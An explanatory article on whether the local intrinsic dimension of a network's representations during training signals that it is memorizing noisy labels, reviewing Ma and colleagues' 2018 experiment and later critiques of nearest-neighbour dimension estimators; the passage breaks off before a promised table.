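# Intrinsic dimension during training as a signal that a network is memorizing noisy labels

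## Noisy labels, memorization and how the dimension of a representation is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. It learns from training examples, which are labeled pictures, and in large collections some labels are wrong. Networks that train for long enough tend to reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones, and they then do worse on new pictures. Someone who trains on such data does not know which labels are wrong, so a warning sign inside the network would be useful. One candidate is the intrinsic dimension of the network's internal activity, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, reported that this dimension falls early in training and, when many labels are wrong, later rises again.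 How useful that observation is depends on how we define wrong labels, memorization and dimension.

### Training, accuracy and memorization

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The activations a picture produces are the layer's *representation* of that picture, so a layer with 512 units places every picture at a point in a space of 512 coordinates. The last layer outputs the class scores, and Ma and colleagues took their measurements at the layer just before it, the *penultimate layer*. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each usually based on a small random batch of examples. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*.

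Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's prediction matches the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is right. Test accuracy is the same share on pictures not used in training, normally with correct labels. Validation accuracy is measured on another held-out set, which researchers check during training. If 40% of the training labels are wrong, a network that always predicts the true class has a training accuracy of 60%. Reaching 100%, which is called *interpolation*, requires fitting every wrong label too.

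Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, follow two fractions of the *corrupted* examples, those whose training label is wrong. The memorized fraction is the share for which the network predicts that wrong label, and the retained fraction is the share for which it still predicts the true class. Training accuracy does not show either fraction, but an experimenter who knows the true classes can measure both.

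"Memorization" has no settled meaning. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in their survey *Memorization in deep learning* that many papers use it as a synonym for learning or fitting. A stricter definition they list, which they credit to Feldman, is the probability that a network trained on an example predicts its training label, minus the probability that it would do so if trained without that example. The common idea is a fit that does not carry over to new examples. A corrupted example counts as memorized if the network predicts the wrong label that the dataset assigned.

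### Kinds of label noise

Most experiments start from a dataset with trusted labels and corrupt some of them on purpose. The *noise rate* is the fraction of training examples whose labels are wrong. In *symmetric* noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, an example keeps its true label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the nine wrong labels with probability 0.4/9, or about 0.044.

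Some researchers let the random draw include the true class, and *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives the probabilities for both conventions. With ten classes, relabelling 40% of the examples then corrupts only 36% of them, because one draw in ten lands on the true class. The conventions differ most when every example is relabelled. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a simple fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after giving every training image a wrong label. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% of random guessing. Unlike labels drawn at random from all ten classes, these labels still carried information, since each named a class that the digit did not belong to, and the network's predictions retained some of it.

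*Pair-flip* noise changes a class's labels to those of one particular other class, so every corrupted 3 is labeled, say, 4. *Co-teaching* (2018) writes both kinds of noise as a matrix with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Symmetric noise spreads the errors in a row over all the other columns, while pair-flip noise puts them all in one. Even at 80% symmetric noise, the true label is still the most common in its class, at 20% compared with about 9% for each other label. Pair-flip noise above 50% gives most of a class's examples the same wrong label, which is why Baygorrea and Gomes stay below that rate.

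In these schemes the chance of an error depends at most on the true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) studies the more realistic case where the chance of an error also depends on the image, so a blurred or ambiguous one is more likely to be mislabelled. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with synthetic noise that had the same class-to-class error rates. The networks memorized the human errors more easily. A signal that works under symmetric noise may therefore behave differently on data that people have mislabelled.

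### Networks can fit anything, but usually not in any order

The modern study of memorization begins with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which replaced all 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 with labels drawn at random from the ten classes and trained standard networks without retuning them. A small version of Inception, an image network with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

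Zhang and colleagues also randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose towards the 90% expected from random guessing. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept one architecture from fitting the random labels but did not stop the others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalize well on natural data. Final training accuracy cannot be used to detect memorization, because a network can reach 100% whether it has learned a great deal or nothing.

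Real and random data affect a network differently even early in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which examples it got wrong. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run, as one would expect if some pictures fit patterns that many pictures share. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often the network got them wrong.

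They then randomized 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the networks fit the noise. Over the same period, the share of validation images that a tiny change to the pixels could push into another class rose sharply, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more intricate. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn shared patterns first and individual wrong labels later. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

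A peak in validation accuracy is indirect evidence about how a network learns the corrupted examples. *Reason to Rote* (2025) tested those examples separately, in language models learning addition from data with some wrong sums. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer on nearly all of the mislabelled training items, although they had never seen those answers in training. They switched to the wrong sums only afterwards. They finished with near-perfect accuracy both on the wrong training labels and on new problems, so memorizing errors need not destroy what a model has learned.

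Networks often learn clean labels before noisy ones, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo 113 and found that accuracy on the noisy labels rose before accuracy on the clean ones, though the difference in speed was modest. They saw the same order early in training on MNIST with a three-layer network. Both experiments used the whole training set at each step, and they argue that a corrupted example can then influence the weights more than a clean one. A signal that relies on clean labels being learned first may therefore depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

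### Dimension from counting neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of an object is the number of coordinates needed to locate any point on it. A thread crumpled up in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate a point. Similarly, representations with hundreds of coordinates may lie close to a curved surface of far fewer dimensions. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own, because a single curve can always pass through all of them. The dimension belongs to the distribution that produced the points, and any figure computed from a sample is an estimate that rests on assumptions.

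The most common assumption is that points are spread evenly over short distances. The number of points inside a ball then grows like the ball's volume, which in $d$ dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power $d$. Two counts are enough to find $d$:

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^d, \qquad d = \frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

If doubling the radius raises the count from 10 points to 40, then $d = \ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$. A rise to 80 would give $d = 3$.

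*Local intrinsic dimensionality*, or LID, applies this idea at a single point. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that another point drawn from the data lies within distance $r$, and let $F'(r)$ be its slope. Then

$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

The fraction compares the relative growth of the neighbour count with the relative growth of the radius. A value of 8 means that increasing a small ball's radius by 1% increases the number of neighbours inside it by about 8%. When $F(r)$ is exactly proportional to $r^d$, the fraction equals $d$ at every radius. In real data, the fraction need not be a whole number.

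Nobody knows $F$ for the representations of a network, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the farthest of which lies at $r_{\max}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

The formula comes from maximum likelihood, which chooses the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. If points fill a $d$-dimensional ball evenly, the logarithm of a point's distance from the centre divided by the radius averages $-1/d$. Inverting the mean logarithm and changing its sign therefore gives an estimate of $d$.

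| Distances to the neighbours | $\ln(r_i/r_{\max})$ | Mean | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.4, 3.7, 4 | −0.288, −0.163, −0.078, 0 | −0.132 | 7.6 |

The outermost neighbour is equally far away in both rows, but the estimate is higher in the second because the other neighbours are closer to that distance. Points in a high-dimensional ball lie mostly near its edge, because halving the radius leaves a quarter of the area in two dimensions but less than a thousandth of the volume in ten.

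The logarithm for the farthest neighbour is always zero. The version in the survey by Binnie and colleagues leaves out this term and divides by $k-1$, which would change 1.7 and 7.6 to 1.3 and 5.7. For a fixed $k$, the two versions differ by a constant factor, so a curve of LID over training turns at the same epoch in both, but absolute values from different studies may not be comparable.

The formula uses only ratios of distances. Multiplying every activation by ten makes every distance ten times larger but leaves the ratios, and therefore the LID estimate, unchanged. LID stays the same if a network's activations only grow in scale during training, but changes if they stretch more in some directions than in others.

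Finding each point's nearest neighbours in a full dataset takes a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues search within random batches of 128 examples and average the resulting dimension estimates. The nearest neighbours in a batch are farther away than those in the full dataset, so the average describes the points at a coarser scale.

### Other estimators, and another quantity with the same name

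Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. The method uses only the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, and finds the dimension that best explains how this ratio varies across all the points. The second neighbour should be more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. On 2,500 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, TwoNN gave 2.01. Like the LID estimate, it is unaffected by the overall scale of the data. It also has the same weaknesses as the LID estimate, and in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) dispute that either one tracks the true dimension of a network's representations.

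Local principal component analysis (PCA) takes the neighbours of a point, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, and counts those with a large variance. The count can depend heavily on the threshold for "large".

All of these methods describe a cloud of points. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) uses "intrinsic dimension" for something else, the number of directions in which a network's weights must be free to move for training to succeed. Li and colleagues freeze the weights at random starting values, allow changes only within a random subspace of $d$ dimensions, and raise $d$ until the network reaches 90% of its normal performance. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the required $d$ was about 750. With shuffled labels, where success could only mean accuracy on the training set, it was 190,000. This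 number also goes up with memorization, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. But each hidden layer of that network had 400 units, so a hidden layer's representations could have at most 400 dimensions.

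## The 2018 experiment in which dimension fell and then rose

Ma and colleagues trained two image classifiers twice each, once with correct labels and once with 40% of the training labels wrong. Both were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. One had 5 layers and was trained on MNIST, and the other had 12 layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. The label noise was symmetric, meaning each wrong label was drawn uniformly at random from the other classes. Training minimized cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is correct.

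Throughout training, Ma and colleagues estimated LID at the penultimate layer, which was layer 4 in the MNIST network and layer 11 in the CIFAR-10 network. Each value was an average over 10 batches of 128 test images. They plotted these averages alongside training and test accuracy.

With correct labels, LID fell as accuracy rose, then levelled off at its lowest value at about the time test accuracy reached its maximum. With noisy labels, LID also fell at first, though not as far. It then rose, while test accuracy, which had been improving, began to drop. Ma and colleagues call the two stages dimensionality compression and dimensionality expansion. They describe the shape of the curves but do not quantify the fall or the rise.

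They saw similar trends in a 6-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and in a 44-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. In a later experiment in the same paper, they trained on all four datasets with ordinary cross-entropy and averaged the final test accuracy over five runs. Wrong labels did a lot of damage in every case:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, 40% wrong labels |
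|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 layers | 99.24% | 68.46% |
| SVHN | 6 layers | 90.12% | 62.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 89.31% | 73.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44 layers | 68.20% | 42.85% |

The experiment therefore links a rise in LID to a loss of test accuracy. It links LID to memorization less directly, because the plots do not show what fraction of the corrupted examples the network had memorized. Ma and colleagues inferred memorization from the fall in test accuracy and from the earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn shared patterns before individual wrong labels.

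### Why a wrong label might raise the dimension

Ma and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, based on what happens to a single mislabelled training picture, such as a cat labelled "dog".

Early in training, the network places the picture among the other cats because it looks like them. The cats lie near a surface of fairly low dimension, so the LID around the picture is low too. With each epoch, training on the wrong label moves the picture's representation closer to the dogs, so its neighbourhood contains more pictures labeled "dog" and fewer cats. But its position still partly reflects the fact that it shows a cat, which keeps it off the surface on which the dogs lie. A surface that includes it as well needs extra dimensions, so the LID around it rises. If training stops early enough, the picture is still among the cats and its LID is still low.

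A correctly labeled picture whose neighbours mostly have correct labels should settle in a region of low dimension. Ma and colleagues expect the dimension to rise eventually even in this case, if training continues long enough to overfit. By their account, then, a rise does not prove that any labels are wrong.

They had already used similar reasoning to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The alteration moves a picture into the region of another class, where it does not fit in, and LID is higher around it. In that case, though, they measured LID at the altered pictures themselves.

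To see how an outlier affects the estimate, suppose the points of one class lie one unit apart along a straight line, and we estimate LID from the 20 nearest neighbours with the formula that Ma and colleagues use.

| Position of the point | Estimated LID |
|---|---|
| On the line | 1.3 |
| 10 units from the line | 4.7 |
| 30 units from the line | 28.8 |

The LID estimate grows because the points on the line are all at nearly the same distance from a faraway point. So the geometric part of the explanation is correct, since a point that stands apart from its neighbours does get a high LID. But the line and the outlier fit in a plane, which has only two dimensions, so a value of 28.8 reflects how isolated the point is, not how many dimensions the data occupy.

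On their conference poster, Ma and colleagues say more simply that noisy examples are hard to compress into low-dimensional surfaces. This version does not require any point to be an outlier, and it would also fit a network in which the arrangement of whole classes became more complicated.

### The curve came from pictures without wrong labels

The explanation is about mislabelled training pictures, but Ma and colleagues calculated their curve from test pictures. Test pictures are not used in training, so no wrong label pulls them towards another class. If the batches held only test pictures, no mislabelled picture entered the calculation, even as a neighbour.

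In the line example, the outlier 30 units away doesn't affect the LID of the points on the line, because it is not among the 20 nearest neighbours of any of them. Similarly, a few misplaced training pictures could have very high LID while the test pictures around them kept the same LID as before. For the test curve to rise, memorizing the wrong labels must also change where the network maps pictures it was not trained on.

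That is plausible, because the same weights determine the position of every picture. Changing the weights to move a mislabelled cat towards the dogs will probably also move some unseen cats that resemble it. A test cat that moves only part of the way ends up between the two classes, far from both, and its LID rises for the same reason the outlier's does.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the first part of this in *Memorization-Dilation*. They trained networks with nine hidden layers to tell apart two classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN or FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). They redrew between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels at random. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels match the original, so at most about 20% of the training labels were wrong.

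They then compared two quantities at the penultimate layer. The first, their measure of memorization, is the total distance from each relabelled training picture to the average test picture of its true class. The second is the spread of the test pictures within each class relative to the separation between classes. On all four datasets, the square root of this spread rose roughly linearly with memorization, as long as memorization was not large. The same line held for cross-entropy and for label smoothing, a variant whose training target gives a little probability to every class. Label smoothing led to less memorization, and the test clusters were correspondingly tighter.

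According to Nguyen and colleagues, this happens because a network has to place similar pictures far apart to fit the wrong labels, and it then becomes worse at placing similar pictures together in general. This supports the idea that memorizing training labels disturbs the representations of test pictures, but it does not show that the disturbance raises their dimension, because representations can spread out without changing dimension. For example, if every cluster doubles in size, the LID within it stays the same. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, the penultimate layer also had only two units, so its representations could never have more than two dimensions. They also compared networks at the end of training, at different noise rates, whereas the curve of Ma and colleagues follows one network over time.

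The batch size also complicates the explanation. In their later experiments, Ma and colleagues used the 20 nearest neighbours within a batch of 128 to estimate LID. A batch of 128 pictures from ten classes contains about 13 of each, so the 20 nearest neighbours of a cat cannot normally all be cats. With 100 classes, a batch contains only one or two pictures of each, so nearly all the neighbours must come from other classes. If Ma and colleagues used the same settings for their first curves, the LID they plotted depended on the positions of the classes relative to one another as well as on the shape of each class. It could have risen because the classes began to overlap, without individual pictures becoming outliers as the explanation describes.

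A direct test would estimate LID separately at the corrupted and the clean training examples in each epoch, and plot both against the memorized fraction. If the explanation is right, LID should rise first and most at the corrupted examples, at about the time the network starts to predict their wrong labels. Ma and colleagues did not report this comparison, so the moving outlier is an informal hypothesis about the cause of the observed fall and rise in the test curve. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) later compared the two groups in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, but with another measure of shape.

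### Regularization can hold the dimension down

If LID rises because a network fits wrong labels, then a training method that makes those labels harder to fit should reduce the rise. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019) provide some evidence on this in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*. They followed Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup, averaging LID at the penultimate layer over 1,280 test images. This time they replaced 60% of the training labels with labels drawn uniformly at random. If the draw included the true class, about 54% of the labels were wrong.

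Dimension still fell and then rose with two existing methods for handling noisy labels, forward correction and hard bootstrapping. Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions using estimates of how often each class receives each wrong label. Hard bootstrapping trains the network on a mixture of the dataset's label and the network's own prediction. Luo and colleagues describe both as poorly regularized, meaning they do little to limit how complicated a function the network can learn.

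Their own method ended with the lowest LID of those they compared. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert f(x_i;\xi_i) - f(x_i;\xi_i')\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the label in the dataset, which may be wrong, and $\ell$ is the loss on that label. The second term is a penalty that does not use the labels. It compares the network's outputs for two randomly altered versions of the same picture, $\xi_i$ and $\xi_i'$. On CIFAR-10 the alterations were random crops and horizontal flips, and $\lambda$ was 300. Luo and colleagues show that when the alterations are tiny random changes to the pixels, the penalty measures how strongly the outputs respond to the input.

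This makes wrong labels harder to memorize. If a mislabeled cat looks almost identical to several correctly labeled cats, the network can predict "dog" for it and "cat" for the others only if its outputs change sharply over a short distance, which the penalty discourages. In accuracy plots for CIFAR-10, networks trained without the penalty lost test accuracy late in training, while those trained with it did not.

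The result fits the view that the rise depends on how far the network fits the wrong labels, not just on their presence in the data. But the penalty might lower LID even if there were no wrong labels to memorize. It pulls different versions of a picture together, and Luo and colleagues expect it to produce tight clusters in a low-dimensional space. Training with the same penalty on clean labels would show how much of the reduction is unrelated to memorizing wrong labels.

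A lower LID at the end of training does not always come with better accuracy on new images. When Ma and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, backward correction, which uses estimated error rates to adjust the loss, gave a low LID but only about 45% test accuracy. They took this as a sign that the network had learned too little. Their own method, which changes the training labels once LID starts to rise, gave a considerably lower LID than forward correction but almost the same accuracy (72.84% compared with 72.41%).

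### Shuffled labels and a different estimator

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found a related effect with TwoNN, which estimates dimension using only the two nearest neighbours of each point. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, once with the true labels and once with all the labels shuffled. The network reached zero training error on the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorizing them.

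Ansuini and colleagues measured the dimension at every layer after training. In the network trained on true labels, the dimension went down from layer to layer. In the one trained on shuffled labels, it grew considerably through the second half of the network. At the output layer, which has ten units, it came close to the maximum of ten. They suggest that such an increase across the final layers could reveal, without a test set, that a network was trained on inconsistent labels.

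Like Ma and colleagues' result, this one associates memorized labels with a higher dimension late in the network, but it uses a different estimator. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019) asked for a clearer distinction between the two estimators. TwoNN gives one dimension for a whole set of points, while LID estimates the dimension around each point.

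But the increase that Ansuini and colleagues found was across layers, not epochs. They measured dimension after training, so their result cannot show whether it first fell during training or when it began to rise. Because every label was shuffled, the network also had no real pattern relating pictures to labels to learn before it started to memorize. The two runs also differed in their training settings. Ansuini and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on the true labels and 500 on the shuffled ones. For the shuffled labels, they also used momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next, and a slightly higher learning rate.

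In another experiment in the same paper, Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with its normal labels. They tracked the dimension of the last hidden layer closely over roughly the first eight epochs, using a low learning rate to see the early changes in more detail. The dimension dropped quickly and then slowly rose again, but there was hardly any overfitting. They concluded that the dimension of this layer is not always a reliable sign that overfitting has begun, and that its behaviour may depend on the network and the data.

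The 12-layer network of Ma and colleagues had shown no such rise on the same dataset with clean labels. The two experiments used different networks, learning rates and estimators, so it is not clear which of these caused the different results. Someone who sees the dimension start to rise would need to know how large a rise to expect from that network on clean data, but they cannot measure this if all their data may contain wrong labels.

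Ansuini and colleagues compared 14 networks already trained on ImageNet and found that those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on the test set. The dimension ranged from about 12 to about 25, and its correlation with error was 0.94. When they trained one architecture 50 times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the correlation between dimension and accuracy disappeared, which they attribute to how little the accuracy varied from run to run. Neither comparison follows a network during training, as a warning sign for memorization would have to.

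### Conditions that the 2018 experiment did not vary

Ma and colleagues left several questions for later work. They had no theory for deriving the dimension of a network's representations from how it trains. They also had not examined how the dimension responds to data augmentation, which shows the network randomly altered versions of each picture, or to regularization such as dropout and batch normalization. (Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread within a batch.) Their later experiments used batch normalization throughout, and those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also used small shifts and flips of the pictures, but they did not turn these on and off to see how each affected LID. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that such choices can matter a good deal.

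They also left open what happens with corrupted pictures and with asymmetric label noise, in which some wrong labels are more likely than others. They tested only symmetric label noise, and their explanation may depend on that. If 40% of the labels are wrong and each class has equally many pictures, about 40 of every 100 training pictures labelled "dog" show something else. Under symmetric noise, those 40 come from nine different classes, four or five from each, and could easily end up as scattered outliers. Under pair-flip noise, all 40 might be cats. They would resemble one another, and could move towards the dogs as a group and form a separate cluster where each has plenty of close neighbours. The network would have memorized just as many wrong labels, but the explanation gives much less reason to expect LID to rise.

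## What nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension measure

The experiments described so far treat a higher estimate as evidence of a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this is a mistake for common estimators based on distances to nearest neighbours, including LID and TwoNN. They prove that ordinary network layers cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them, yet the estimates still go up. They compare the layers of one trained network, whereas Ma and colleagues followed one layer over many epochs, so their argument does not directly refute the 2018 result. However, the estimate in that experiment may also have risen without a rise in dimension.

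### Layers cannot raise the dimension, but the estimates rise

The theorem is about *pointwise dimension*. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}.$$

If the probability is proportional to $r^3$ near $x$, the limit is 3. Schulte and Rügamer show that LID estimates and TwoNN both approach this limit as the sample grows and the neighbours get closer.

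A map $f$ is *Lipschitz* if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor $L$, so that $\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\lVert x-y\rVert$ for every pair of points. Convolutions, pooling, batch normalization and ReLU (which replaces negative activations with zero) are all Lipschitz once training has fixed the weights, and so is any chain of them. The standard self-attention in transformers is Lipschitz only when the activations are bounded.

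The proof starts with a small ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. The map sends every point in this ball to somewhere within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$. If $\nu$ is the distribution of the data after the map, then

$$\nu\big(B(f(x),L\rho)\big) \ge \mu\big(B(x,\rho)\big).$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\ln(L\rho)$, which is negative when $\rho$ is small, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\ln \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\ln (L\rho)} \le \frac{\ln \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\ln \rho + \ln L}.$$

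As $\rho$ shrinks, $\ln\rho$ goes to minus infinity, so the constant $\ln L$ becomes negligible. The left side becomes the dimension after the map and the right side the dimension before it. Repeating this for each layer gives the theorem that the dimension at any layer is at most the dimension at the layer before. The theorem also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces, such as one for each class.

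In many image classifiers, however, TwoNN estimates rise through the early layers before they fall. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet classes, so mixing classes is not the only cause. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. As a minimum test for any new estimator, they propose that its values should not increase from layer to layer in a Lipschitz network. Several popular estimators fail this test, and passing it would not prove an estimator correct.

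### Estimates can be too low or too high

Researchers already knew that these estimators underestimate dimension when it is high, and they often treat the results as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeating this 20 times for each dimension. The estimates from both TwoNN and LID with 20 neighbours fell further below the true dimension as it increased, and changing the number of neighbours did not remove the underestimation.

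Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, reports estimates from Gride, a version of TwoNN that can also compare more distant neighbours. For 32,000 points from a 50-dimensional cube, the estimated dimension was 34 using the first and second neighbours and 30 using the 16th and 32nd. For a two-dimensional square, the estimates were 1.97 and 1.98.

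One reason the estimates are too low is that most points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its edge and have no neighbours on one side. But *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) also tested spheres, which have no edge, and TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood counterpart of the LID formula still underestimated the dimension by increasing amounts as it rose to 20. With only 1,000 points, the neighbours were too far apart for the surface between them to be nearly flat.

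Estimates can also be too high. Binnie and colleagues sampled 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional shapes, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space. With many neighbours, the maximum-likelihood estimate was too low for the sphere and too high for the rotations. A network that changes the shape of its representations could therefore change the estimate without changing the dimension. Noise can cause much larger errors. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) applied TwoNN to 500 noisy points in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN overestimated dimensions between 1 and 8 by factors of roughly 2 to 18, including an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1.

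If the bias only grew steadily with dimension, it would make a rise in the curve look smaller but could not create one. Such a bias has a harder time explaining the result for early layers, because the estimates there move in a direction the true dimension cannot.

### The spread of variance across directions

The pattern across layers is similar in many independently trained networks, so the estimates probably reflect a real property of the representations. Schulte and Rügamer looked for this property in three language models, using the representations of 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This moved their ratios towards one, which raised the estimated dimension. Layer width cannot explain the increase, since every layer had 4,096 coordinates.

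The closest match was with the entropy of the variance. Suppose the representations vary along perpendicular directions, and direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total variance. The entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is higher when the variance is spread more evenly. Two directions with equal shares of the variance give 0.69, while shares of 90% and 10% give 0.33, although the data can be two-dimensional in both cases. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy and estimated dimension rose and fell across layers in very similar ways in convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models. They suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread. Their evidence is a similarity between curves across layers, though, and they did not follow networks through training or vary the label noise.

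### What the theorem allows between epochs

Let $f_t$ be the map from a picture to the penultimate layer after epoch $t$. By the theorem, the dimension of $f_t$'s output is at most that of the pictures, for every $t$. The theorem does not relate the output of $f_{60}$ to that of $f_{10}$, because $f_{60}$ is applied to the pictures and not to the output of $f_{10}$. If $f_{10}$ collapses more directions than $f_{60}$, the true dimension can rise between the two epochs, up to the dimension of the pictures.

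A simple case shows how this could happen and why it would be hard to recognize. Suppose the pictures vary in two independent ways, $a$ and $b$, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the network maps them to $(a, wb)$. If $w$ is 0 at epoch 10 and 1 at epoch 60, the dimension rises from one to two.

But the true dimension is two even when $w$ is 0.01, because it is defined using balls much smaller than the strip's width. With 128 points, the 20 nearest neighbours of a point in the middle reach about eight times as far as the strip is wide, so the estimate is close to one. As $w$ grows from 0.01 to 1, the variance becomes more evenly spread and the estimate rises towards two, while the true dimension stays the same. Schulte and Rügamer think that differences in the estimates across layers also reflect how evenly the variance is spread.

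Estimates can rise during training on ordinary labels too. Doimo followed several layers of ResNet152, a deep convolutional network, over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. The estimated dimension peaked in all of them during the first 8 to 13 epochs. It then fell steadily in the layers towards the output and stayed roughly stable in the first 10 to 30 layers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite order with noisy labels, a fall followed by a rise, so the direction of change at one moment in training is not enough to diagnose memorization.

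### LID as a growth rate

Ma and colleagues could reply that their curve shows a growth rate at the scale of the neighbours they used, and that the theorem does not limit growth rates at a finite distance. Before they take the limit at zero distance, they define LID at a finite distance as the rate at which the number of neighbours grows there. They also write that LID is influenced by the dimension of the surface near a point but is not equal to it.

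For example, suppose points are spread evenly along a line and we measure distances from its midpoint. A map leaves the points within distance 1 where they are and shrinks the part of each distance beyond 1 to a tenth, so that a point at distance 2 moves to 1.1. The map never moves two points farther apart, and the line remains one-dimensional. But increasing the radius from 1 to 1.01 now takes in 10% more points instead of 1% more, so the growth rate just beyond distance 1 rises from 1 to 10.

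A result about language models strengthens the case for working at a finite distance. Schulte and Rügamer note that a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of prompts, so the representations at any layer also form a countable set. The true dimension of such a set is zero whatever the model has learned, so it cannot be used to detect memorization. If dimension estimates are useful for language models, it must be because they pick up structure at larger distances.

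The reply does not support another claim Ma and colleagues make in the 2018 paper, that the network increases the dimension of its subspaces later in training to accommodate noisy labels. A higher growth rate at a finite distance does not establish this, because it means only that the distances to a point's neighbours have become more alike. The reason for that change depends on which points those neighbours are.

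### Twenty neighbours in a batch of 128

Ma and colleagues say that a batch must be large enough for a point's nearest neighbours to remain close to it. But with their later settings, a CIFAR-10 picture shares its batch with only about a dozen others of its own class. The estimate uses 20 neighbours, and only about 3% of the pictures in a random batch have at least 20 others of their own class, so the rest must have some neighbours from other classes.

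The following calculation, which is not from the paper, applies the paper's formula and settings to invented distances to show how much this could matter. Suppose a picture has 12 neighbours from its own class, all equally far away, and 8 from other classes. Seven of those 8 are at 0.95 of the largest distance and one is at the largest distance. The table shows how the estimate changes when only the 12 same-class neighbours move.

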